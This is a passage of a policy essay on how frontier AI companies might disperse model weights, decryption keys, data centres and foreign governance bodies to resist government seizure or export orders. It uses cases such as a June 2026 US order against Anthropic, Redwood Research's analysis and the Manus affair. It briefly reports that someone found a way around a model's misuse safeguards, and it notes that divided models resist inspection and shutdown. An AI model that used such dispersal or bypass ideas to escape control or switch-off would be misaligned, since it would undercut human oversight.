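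A government might collect the parts of a model one at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps changing the parts so that old ones don't fit new ones. Suppose the last step in one country's part multiplies by 6 and the first step in the next country's part multiplies by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The two sites pick a random number, say 3, and the first site multiplies its weight by it while the second divides by it. The weights are now 18 and 2/3, and together they still multiply by 12. But someone who stole the 6 before the change and the 2/3 after it would have weights that multiply by only 4, and the stolen copy would fail. The real method does the same with large random matrices and their inverses.

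Long and colleagues found that a thief with mismatched parts of a one-billion-parameter model would need at least 60% of the computing used to train one from scratch to retrain them into a working model. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to the model's response time. These results come from simulations on a single machine, in which the researchers made every boundary between layers inconsistent. A model divided among four countries would have only three such boundaries, which may take less computing to repair. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which proposed such models, set a higher standard, that extracting the model should take more computing than training it again.

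The defence fails if governments seize all the parts on the same day, or if the company still has the original, undivided model. Long and colleagues also warn that nobody can inspect or disable a divided model's weights in the usual way, which could help people run harmful services. That danger grows as the company adds spare holders for each part, because then no single host state can switch the model off.

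The company could instead divide only the stored files, as Forethought's proposal for nine founding countries would, and reassemble them before use. This would not slow the model, but every data centre that ran it would have a complete copy of it.

### The Eternity Service

The idea of copying files across borders to thwart a government is at least thirty years old. In 1996 *The Eternity Service*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, proposed a storage network from which nobody could delete anything. Anderson was responding to the Church of Scientology, which had used court orders and raids in 1995 to remove leaked documents from the internet. It raided a site in the United States in August and an internet provider in Amsterdam in September, then targeted a Finnish service that let people send messages anonymously. Printed books had been harder to suppress. Printers had produced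 some 50,000 copies of William Tyndale's translation of the New Testament by the time the authorities executed him for it.

In the simplest version, a customer pays 100 servers around the world to keep a file. The customer keeps a record of ten of them, chosen at random, to check that they still hold the file, and destroys the list of the other 90. A judge can force the customer to name the ten servers and have them erase their copies, but the other 90 copies remain in unknown places. Once out of the judge's reach, the customer broadcasts a request, and the surviving servers send the file back anonymously. The service has no head office for anyone to coerce, and threatening users won't get a file removed because they can't delete their own files.

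Anderson also wanted to protect the people who ran the servers. Before deleting a file, an operator would have to declare under oath that they were acting freely. An operator forced to delete a file would have to commit perjury, and courts in most countries won't order people to commit crimes. This resembles the defence that banks have built on foreign secrecy laws, and a judge might likewise treat it as an obstacle the company had made for itself. *Ross Anderson's Eternity service* (1996), a reply on the cypherpunks mailing list that July, asked whether a service that seemed to exist largely to get around legal restrictions could be legal.

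Anderson was protecting availability, meaning that people can still get the file. He complained that nearly all serious research on computer security concerned secrecy or accuracy instead. The imbalance has lasted. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) classified 120 studies of the security of AI services, of which only 13.3% concerned availability and cost, accountability, or whether customers get the model they pay for.

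Anderson's customers needed only one copy of a file to survive, but an AI company that fears misuse needs to keep every copy of its model from the wrong government. Five full copies in five countries are like a divided key with a threshold of one, because any one copy is enough to obtain the model. If each government has a one-in-five chance of taking its copy, the company will almost certainly keep at least one, but there is a 67% chance that at least one government gets the model. Anderson said his service could not keep files confidential and left users to encrypt them. A company that stored encrypted weights this way would again have to decide who holds the key.

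A model also differs from a leaked document because its maker may need to withdraw it. If a company finds that its model helps people make biological weapons, a copy that nobody can delete is a disaster. The company could hide the model's files, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive. But serving it to millions of people takes large buildings with heavy power connections, which any government can find.

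### Would a government seize what it can't fully capture?

Bostrom argues that dispersal could deter the US government from confiscating an AI company, because it might be less likely to try if it knew that important data centres and weights would remain overseas. He mainly wants to reassure investors. His plan invites people and governments around the world, including rivals of the United States, to buy shares in an American AI company, and they will hesitate if they expect the US government to take it. He adds that host states could seize the assets on their soil as a last resort if the United States broke its promises. He would disperse data centres only as far as security allows.

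Keeping assets in several countries reduces what a government gains by confiscating those within its reach, but this works better for data centres than for weights. Suppose a government values a company's data centres at 60 and its current model at 40. If the company moves half its data centres abroad, confiscation yields 30 less. If it also sends a copy of the weights abroad but keeps one at home, confiscation still yields 70, because the copy at home works just as well. To deny the government the model's 40 too, the company would have to keep no readable weights at home, and then it could not serve the model from its data centres there.

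Keeping copies of a model's weights in other countries does not stop a government that seizes one copy from using the model. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. The laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection, so someone had to carry the weights in. OpenAI was cooperating, but a government could install a seized copy in the same way.

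Bostrom could reply that a seized model soon becomes outdated. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a government that wants the next one needs the company's researchers and enough chips to train it. If those were abroad, the government would seize a model that was falling behind, and the company could carry on elsewhere, but only if it had enough computing there to train a leading model. The deterrent is therefore stronger against a government that wants the company's future profits and models than against one that wants today's model for a war or an election.

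### Leicht's case against moving a whole company

In early March 2026, a week after the Pentagon said it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, some Europeans suggested that the company move to Europe. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that it could not.

Computing capacity was the main obstacle. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a project that included a 2.2-gigawatt campus, as well as capacity from Google and a separate $50 billion data centre deal. All the supercomputers in EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000 AI chips between them. The ratio is about 17 to one, but this is only a rough comparison because the chips differ in power. Europe's most ambitious private project, a one-gigawatt French supercomputer, had only reached a memorandum of understanding. The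 EU's planned "gigafactories", large public-private computing centres, would not open before 2028.

Leicht doubted that Anthropic could leave and keep using its American data centres, since the US government could restrict a foreign company's access to them. The move would also have disrupted its plans for a stock-market listing, which it was racing OpenAI to complete first. Anthropic believes that the next few years will be decisive for AI, so it would be especially unwilling to fall behind, even briefly. Leicht thought even a public invitation would do harm. The US government knew the company couldn't leave, so an offer would give Anthropic no leverage and would force it to reject it loudly or look disloyal.

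Leicht proposed instead that a "sizeable minority" of American developers' computing, business and government work should move to allied democracies over time. Host states could attract it with long government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, lower taxes, quick permits for power plants and data centres, and copyright rules at least as permissive as America's. The copyright rules matter because they affect where companies train models. If a company used Europe only to serve customers and still trained every model in America, its most important work would not have moved. Leicht expects the plan to fail if Washington sees it as an attempt to take its AI companies, so he would present it as allies investing in American firms.

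Keeping model weights and data centres in several countries is more realistic than moving a company, but would protect it much less. If the company had a minority of its computing abroad, it could still serve some customers after its home state closed the rest, provided local staff had a full copy of the weights and the authority to run the model. It probably couldn't train a competitive new model with the computing it had left.

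### Where the computing is in late 2026

Estimates of each country's share of AI computing power vary with what they count, but the United States has the largest share in all of them. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the performance of the AI computing clusters tracked by the research group Epoch AI, and China had 15%. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the bank MUFG, gives the same shares for 2025–26, but it cites Epoch and may be repeating the older data. It puts the EU below 5%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (June 2026) measures computing by electrical power and puts China's current share at about 11%.

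World AI computing capacity is growing so fast that a country has to build quickly just to keep its share. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. In Europe 2031's baseline, Europe has 21 gigawatts in 2031 but still only about 5% of the world total. China has about 15%, other countries outside the United States about 11%, and the United States a little under 70%.

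Individual American companies are planning on a similar scale. Anthropic promised in April to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Five gigawatts would be nearly a quarter of the 21 gigawatts forecast for all of Europe.

Public information about where each company's computing is located is patchy. Augment reports that the Google chips Anthropic is leasing will go to sites in New York, Texas and Louisiana, among other places. Forkast describes a lease on SpaceX's Colossus data centre at about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and a deal for two gigawatts of AMD chips. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. That protects it if one supplier runs short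 or raises prices, but gives it little protection from the US government, which can give orders to all four named companies.

Ownership causes the same problem for data centres abroad. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If an AI company rents chips in Frankfurt from one of them, German police can enter the building, but the US government can order the owner to cut the AI company off. To avoid this, the AI company would need to rent from a local owner, and few have enough chips. US limits on exporting chips and weights are a further obstacle.

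### What a host state gains

A host state can keep foreign agents out of a data centre, guard it against sabotage, and forbid anyone to remove the machines, but it can't keep a centrally run service going if headquarters withdraws the keys or stops sending updates. A host state that wants guaranteed service therefore has reason to demand a full copy of the model and local staff who can run it, though this arrangement also gives the state the most to seize.

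The host government can also switch the site off, which requires only control of the power supply. Leicht argues that countries that could take 10% of the world's inference computing (the computing that runs models, as opposed to training them) offline could raise prices everywhere and hurt others, even if most of that computing had been for their own use. He compares them to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, which have influenced much larger powers with single-digit shares of world oil supply.

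Ten percent of AI computing would be hard to assemble. On Europe 2031's forecast, it would take all the computing in Europe and nearly half of the computing elsewhere outside the United States and China. Much of that computing might not matter to the leading AI companies, since Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing probably did not go to them. The comparison with oil also overstates the host states' leverage. An oil exporter can sell to someone else, but a data centre without a leading model has to run a weaker one. Its chips will also need replacing within several years, probably from American designers. Switching off a data centre would hurt the company most during a computing shortage, when it had no spare capacity elsewhere.

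The most practical benefit may be bargaining power. Leicht worries that American companies could break their contracts and stop supplying foreign customers with their best models, whether by choice or under government pressure. A host state could threaten to shut down the data centre on its soil if its citizens lose access to the latest model. The company would then have more to lose by breaking the contract, which might give it an argument to use with its own government.

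Allies have some leverage even without hosting weights or data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the United States depends on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan, and researchers from Britain and Canada. Yet he proposes a joint project with computing clusters in the United States, under American security staff, because he worries about espionage and sabotage. Allies would share the costs and could withdraw, but Washington would probably make the final decisions. Withholding chipmaking machines would slow future production without affecting models already running, whereas a host state can stop its data centre the same day. Belfield concedes that East Asian allies would find it hard to defy a country that defends them against China, which would still be true if they hosted data centres.

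Spreading computing across more countries would make an international agreement on AI harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart note that when computing is concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments have to cooperate for verification to work. If leading companies spread their chips across ten more countries, inspectors would need permission from ten more governments, and a host state strong enough to keep American agents out of a data centre could also keep the inspectors out.

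## Export controls on models, chips and foreign staff

The US government can require an American AI company to get a licence to put weights, chips or keyholders in other countries. The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In June 2026, without sending anyone into a data centre, the department used these powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models three days after their release.

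### How the rules follow an item abroad

BIS's *Part 734*, the regulation that sets out what the rules apply to, defines four main kinds of transaction that may need a licence.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | Shipping AI chips from Texas to Frankfurt |
| Re-export | Sending it from one foreign country to another | Moving the chips from Frankfurt to Singapore |
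| In-country transfer | Changing who uses it, or for what, within one foreign country | Selling the chips to another company in Singapore |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | Showing controlled designs to a French engineer in San Francisco |

The rules also cover deemed re-exports, such as when staff at a Frankfurt office show controlled designs to an engineer from India. A "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere.

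Items of American origin stay under US export rules wherever they are. If a German company buys American chips and moves them to Singapore two years later, the US government can still require a licence for the move. The rules also cover some foreign-made goods produced with particular American technology or software, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the AI chips that American companies design. Many items need no licence for most destinations, but the Commerce Department can add a requirement after an item has left the United States. Under the rules, obeying a foreign law does not excuse anyone from obeying the American one, so a company can't escape the requirement by citing a blocking statute.

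Whether a buyer needs a US licence for advanced chips depends on its ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, BIS has required licences for buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary therefore needs a licence even for chips it installs in Norway.

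A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this approach to remote use. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting requirements. An American AI company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would probably lose the exemption and need a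 licence for each delivery of chips.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US government first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the rule covered models with unpublished weights that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargoes were subject to near-total restrictions, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import.

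In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations had taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The provisions on weights were still in the published regulations in April 2026. One of them brought weights produced outside the United States under American jurisdiction if the data centre that produced them used controlled American chips. It also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights. A company that trained its next model in Paris would have needed chips that American export controls didn't cover to avoid the rule, and few such chips exist. A later administration could revive the provision.

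Under the general regulations, a company can store unclassified software or technology abroad without exporting it if the files are encrypted end to end to a high standard. The company also can't deliberately store them in an arms-embargoed country or give any third party the means to decrypt them. An American company could probably keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Zurich on these terms. But if it knows that giving someone the key would release controlled material without permission, it needs the same permission to send the key as to send the material.

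### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. Fable 5 was available to the public and had similar underlying capabilities, with safeguards against misuse.

Someone then showed the government a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, attributed the finding to a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. In the accounts given in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the method exposed something that could work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities,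 which other public models could also find.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for specified exports and takes effect without public consultation. This one covered every destination and any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. An order covering nearly everyone outside the United States, and many people inside it, was new.

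The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell which of its customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its other models running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the two models.

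Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and a second letter followed on 26 June. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

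Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

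Lutnick added that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let the government test new frontier models before their release. The government thus used an order stopping one service to gain a say in how the company releases later ones. It also gained influence over Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate (S&P Global, 2026).

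### Was access to the models an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal provisions that the letter relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

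Both provisions concern exports, and it is doubtful that giving a customer access to a model over the internet counts as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

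The government could reply that a rival with access to a model can copy it through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* rejects this argument because the regulations exclude a close equivalent. Software companies distribute programs as object code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

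Rozenshtein suggests a better theory for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might be technology, and sending that answer abroad might be an export. This theory would cover some answers, but not a contract summary for a French lawyer. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the two kinds of answer. The company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

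The order's geographical scope is also hard to defend. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered even Canada and Japan. The government might answer that Chinese intelligence officers can open accounts in Canada, but requiring a licence for every foreigner is a very broad response to that problem.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the Act's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before it identified an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for an is-informed letter. That may be right for letters under the military intelligence rule, but it doesn't settle whether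 the department could skip the steps in the emerging technology provision.

No court has ruled on any of this, and an order that lasts 18 days can achieve its purpose before a judge has time to examine it. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority, and asked the judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

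The objections are also weakest against the controls that would most hinder a dispersed company. Calling a customer's conversation with Claude an export is a stretch, but sending the weights to Zurich is much closer to an ordinary export. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for the government's authority. He adds that a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users but would still have barred some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from their work. A court that struck down the ban on remote customers could therefore leave in place a ban on foreign copies of the weights and on foreign engineers and keyholders.

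### What a similar order would do to keyholders and foreign sites

Suppose Anthropic had encrypted Fable's weights and divided the key among five people, any three of whom could unlock them together. Two live in the United States, and the others are Swiss, Japanese and Brazilian citizens living in their home countries. Because those three could unlock the weights by themselves, the company would probably need a licence to give them their parts of the key under a letter like Lutnick's. If they already had the parts, such a letter could make their role unlawful within an afternoon, even if it was lawful when they accepted it. Employees who then sent them the encrypted file or helped them to open it would risk prosecution, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

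The company might reduce this risk by having three American keyholders and two foreign ones, and requiring any four of the five to unlock the weights. The foreigners could not unlock the weights by themselves, so their parts of the key would not release anything to them, and the Americans would need at least one foreigner's consent. If the decryption took place in the United States and the foreigners sent only their contributions to it, no readable weights would leave the country. This seems the most defensible design under the rule on keys, though neither BIS nor a court appears to have considered one like it.

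The arrangement would have two drawbacks. It would protect against misuse but not against a shutdown, because the US government could keep the weights locked by stopping two of the American keyholders. The foreign keyholders also might not know what they were approving. The June letter barred foreigners from access to the models, so a Swiss keyholder could not have tested a new version for missing safeguards before helping to unlock it.

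A similar order could also stop sites abroad from operating. Suppose the company had a full copy of Fable running in Frankfurt. Moving that copy to Paris would be a re-export, and giving it to a new operator in Germany would be an in-country transfer. Letting German engineers inspect it might count as a release of controlled technology. The company's lawyers in San Francisco would probably tell the Frankfurt staff to switch the model off, without anyone needing to seize the building or ask the German government for help.

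An independent German operator with its own staff and copy of the model could refuse a US demand. The US government would then have to target the operator's supplies. BIS could put the operator on the Entity List, its export blacklist, which would stop American firms from sending it controlled chips or software. The site could keep running until its machines wore out or its model fell too far behind.

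The events of June did not test any such arrangement. Anthropic complied within hours, and it had not set up independent foreign operators or keyholders to resist an order. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted the dispute over quickly. The episode is good evidence of how fast an ordinary American company obeys an export order, but not of what a company would do after years of preparing to resist. The government also did not ask for the weights or try to run the models against Anthropic's wishes. A divided key might still have prevented such use, even with every customer cut off.

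The order also hurt the government, because it took a leading American product away from American customers and alarmed allies. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order was probably not an attempt to cut Europe off, because export control, which applies to foreigners, was the only legal tool immediately available. A company spread across countries is still exposed, because whatever the government's reason for acting, the tool it can use most quickly falls hardest on foreign staff and foreign sites.

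A company that wants copies of its model weights abroad would therefore have to send them before a dispute begins. Because the 2025 rule is not being enforced and the June letter was withdrawn, an American company can probably still send weights to most friendly countries without a licence, but Commerce officials could change that as soon as they learn of the plan.

### Redwood Research's case that companies cannot leave

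*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines what would happen if a leading company tried to move entirely out of American reach in 2026 or soon after. This would be a larger step than sending copies abroad. To become independent, the company would need to have its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad and stop using American cloud providers.

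Chips are harder to move abroad than models or staff. If the company shipped its own chips to another country, that would be an export even if it sold nothing, and the US president can have the export rules changed without asking Congress. Smuggling would not work at this scale. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, so a company with two million chips would need about 500 shipments of 4,000 each. Officials could also watch the few large buildings that hold the chips.

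The government could then use its emergency economic powers to block payments, since almost any relocation would involve a foreign buyer, landlord or bank. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only when there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and Redwood expects that powerful AI outside American control would count as one. Redwood doesn't think the Supreme Court's ruling against President Trump's tariffs under the Act changes this, because tariffs are taxes, while the Act expressly allows the president to block transactions.

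If the company abandoned its American assets and started again, it would still need new chips, and the US government could threaten to cut off foreign chipmakers from American equipment and software if they supplied it. Nearly every major international bank does business in the United States and would refuse the company as a customer, so the company would struggle even to pay salaries. Taking the weights would be a crime, and Redwood thinks officials would notice if a highly capable model appeared abroad without the long training run needed to produce it.

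Redwood also argues that the government would want to use these powers. It compares a leading AI company leaving to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and the government has bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel to keep production at home. Redwood concludes that companies can't use the threat of leaving to bargain over regulation. It also thinks a president could more easily stop a company from leaving than nationalise it, because blocking exports does not require a vote in Congress.

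The June order supports much of this. Lutnick needed only a letter to impose it, and Kessler said that no other department had to approve it. The letter took effect the same day. Anthropic had only declined to withdraw a product, and an attempt to leave the country would surely alarm officials more.

### Weak points in the argument

The emergency powers may be less certain than Redwood suggests. The statute requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, but an American company's decision to move is made inside the country. The statute also forbids the president to block exports of "informational materials". Fable and its answers arguably qualify, according to the *Harvard Law Review* essay. A company could try the same argument for model weights, but a court might take months to decide, and a company with frozen bank accounts could not wait that long.

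Redwood's case is also weaker when people move without the company. Redwood concedes that employees could probably leave with their private money, but doubts that what they remember would let them compete with American firms. Mistral offers some support for both points. Researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, and no government stopped them. But it has had far less computing power than the American leaders and has not overtaken them, which suggests that a government has less need to stop researchers from leaving if it keeps the chips.

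Redwood expects a serious backlash even if a company moves its staff and data centres abroad slowly. Its best evidence is a Biden-era rule that required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States, but the Trump administration dropped it. The November 2026 rule favours companies with American headquarters that want chips in Singapore or Brazil. Leicht's plan to move a sizeable minority of computing to allies would therefore face few legal obstacles at first.

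This tolerance depends on the company remaining under American control. A company might put 40% of its chips abroad without an objection from Washington, but it would gain no independence if headquarters could still switch them all off. To become independent, it would have to give a foreign body its own copy of the weights and authority over the staff. That could be a single transaction, which the Commerce Department could forbid with one letter. Moving chips gradually beforehand would still help, because the US government can't recall them from Frankfurt as easily as it can stop them at a port in Texas. The company would then have working equipment abroad when the dispute began, although its supplier could refuse to repair it.

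Redwood argues that the US government would also block a move to a friendly country. It cites American pressure on foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, on allies to restrict chip sales to China, and on European companies to obey sanctions against Iran. These cases show that the United States is willing to pressure allies and often succeeds. They are weaker evidence about a host government that wants the company enough to accept some harm, as Britain might after its approaches to Anthropic.

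The June order supports Redwood's point better than Redwood's own examples do. At first, Lutnick made no exception for any ally, even for a British institute that was testing the models for safety. The government might well be gentler with a company that moved to London than with one that moved to Beijing. Redwood expects narrower penalties in such a case, such as prosecuting executives and cutting off American cloud services, though those two would be enough for most companies.

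The argument applies least to a company that stays in the United States and disperses only a few things. It could store an encrypted backup in Zurich without exporting any chips, and appoint two foreign keyholders without finding a new bank. Dispersing so little would gain the company little independence, but it might still protect its stored weights.

### China's draft controls and the case of Manus

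China has proposed rules aimed more directly at dispersal. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

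The Chinese draft is nearly the reverse of the June order, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models wherever the machines were. Under the draft, a company could serve customers in Jakarta from a data centre in Guizhou, but might need a licence to put the same model on a server in Jakarta. A Chinese company could avoid that restriction by publishing its weights, because the government can't keep them in China once anyone can download them. But the company would then lose control over who uses the model.

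Manus shows that moving a company's headquarters may not end the home state's power over it. Chinese founders launched Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and coding, in March 2025. It ran on other companies' models, including Claude, so the company had no frontier model of its own to move. Within months the company had raised money from an American venture capital firm, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

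China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had called two founders to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the sale and told the parties to withdraw from it.

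Manus had already done much of what Redwood considers difficult. It had moved its headquarters, many of its employees and its source of funding, and it had few chips of its own because it rented computing power. China allowed these moves and acted only when an American company was about to take control of Manus. By then the product and its buyer were outside China, but two of the people who had built the product were in China.

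## Placing boards, trusts and subsidiaries abroad

Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, but two of its founders remained within China's reach. An AI company could instead keep its staff and chips at home and give a body in another country the power to refuse a government's demands. That body could be a Swiss foundation, which costs far less than a data centre. How much protection it gives depends on its powers and on whether the company can take them back.

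### What a foreign body can do

| Power | How the body could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | Replace directors who give in to a government | Their successors face the same order |
| Withhold consent | Refuse to approve retraining or a transfer of weights | Staff may be able to go ahead anyway |
| Own intellectual property | Refuse to license the model | Legal ownership doesn't stop anyone from copying a file |
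| Operate a service | Keep the model running after headquarters stops | It needs its own chips, staff and copy of the weights |

Suppose a Swiss foundation can elect and remove most of the directors of a Delaware company. The US government orders the company to retrain its model without safeguards, and the directors agree. The foundation dismisses them, but their replacements would still be running an American company, so they too must comply, resign or risk prosecution. Several rounds of resignations would cause delay and bad publicity, but the order would remain in force.

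The company's charter could also require the foundation's consent before anyone changes the safeguards. Such a clause binds the company in a dispute with the foundation, but it can't override a federal statute. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for breaking a contract to obey an order under the Act, so the foundation would struggle to win compensation in an American court.

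### When a veto is real

Three questions help to show whether a foreign body could really stop something:

- Who can dismiss its members?
- Who holds the assets that the government wants?
- Can staff at home act without it?

If the company's own board can replace the foundation's members, a government can order the board to do so. If the weights are in Texas, the foundation's refusal doesn't block access to them. If engineers in San Francisco can retrain the model with their ordinary passwords, the foundation can only object afterwards.

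The trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors is the best-known outside body with power over a leading AI company. Anthropic describes the five trustees as having no financial interest in the company (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their task as balancing investors' interests against the public's. The trust was not designed to resist a government.

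Moving Anthropic's trust to Geneva would not change much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so outsiders can't check every way of removing the trustees or dissolving the trust. After the move, the company would still hold the weights, and its engineers could retrain a model without the trustees' permission.

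### SWIFT moves its data out of Virginia

SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. In 2001 it stored every message for 124 days at two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so that either could take over if the other failed.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on SWIFT's American operation for large batches of messages, which it used to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT complied but negotiated terms that let analysts search the messages only in terrorism investigations and let SWIFT's representatives watch the searches and stop them. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006, and in September Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law.

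American officials could not dismiss SWIFT's board, but this made little difference while SWIFT kept a full copy of its data in Virginia. SWIFT therefore built a data centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it kept messages between European banks only there and in the Netherlands.

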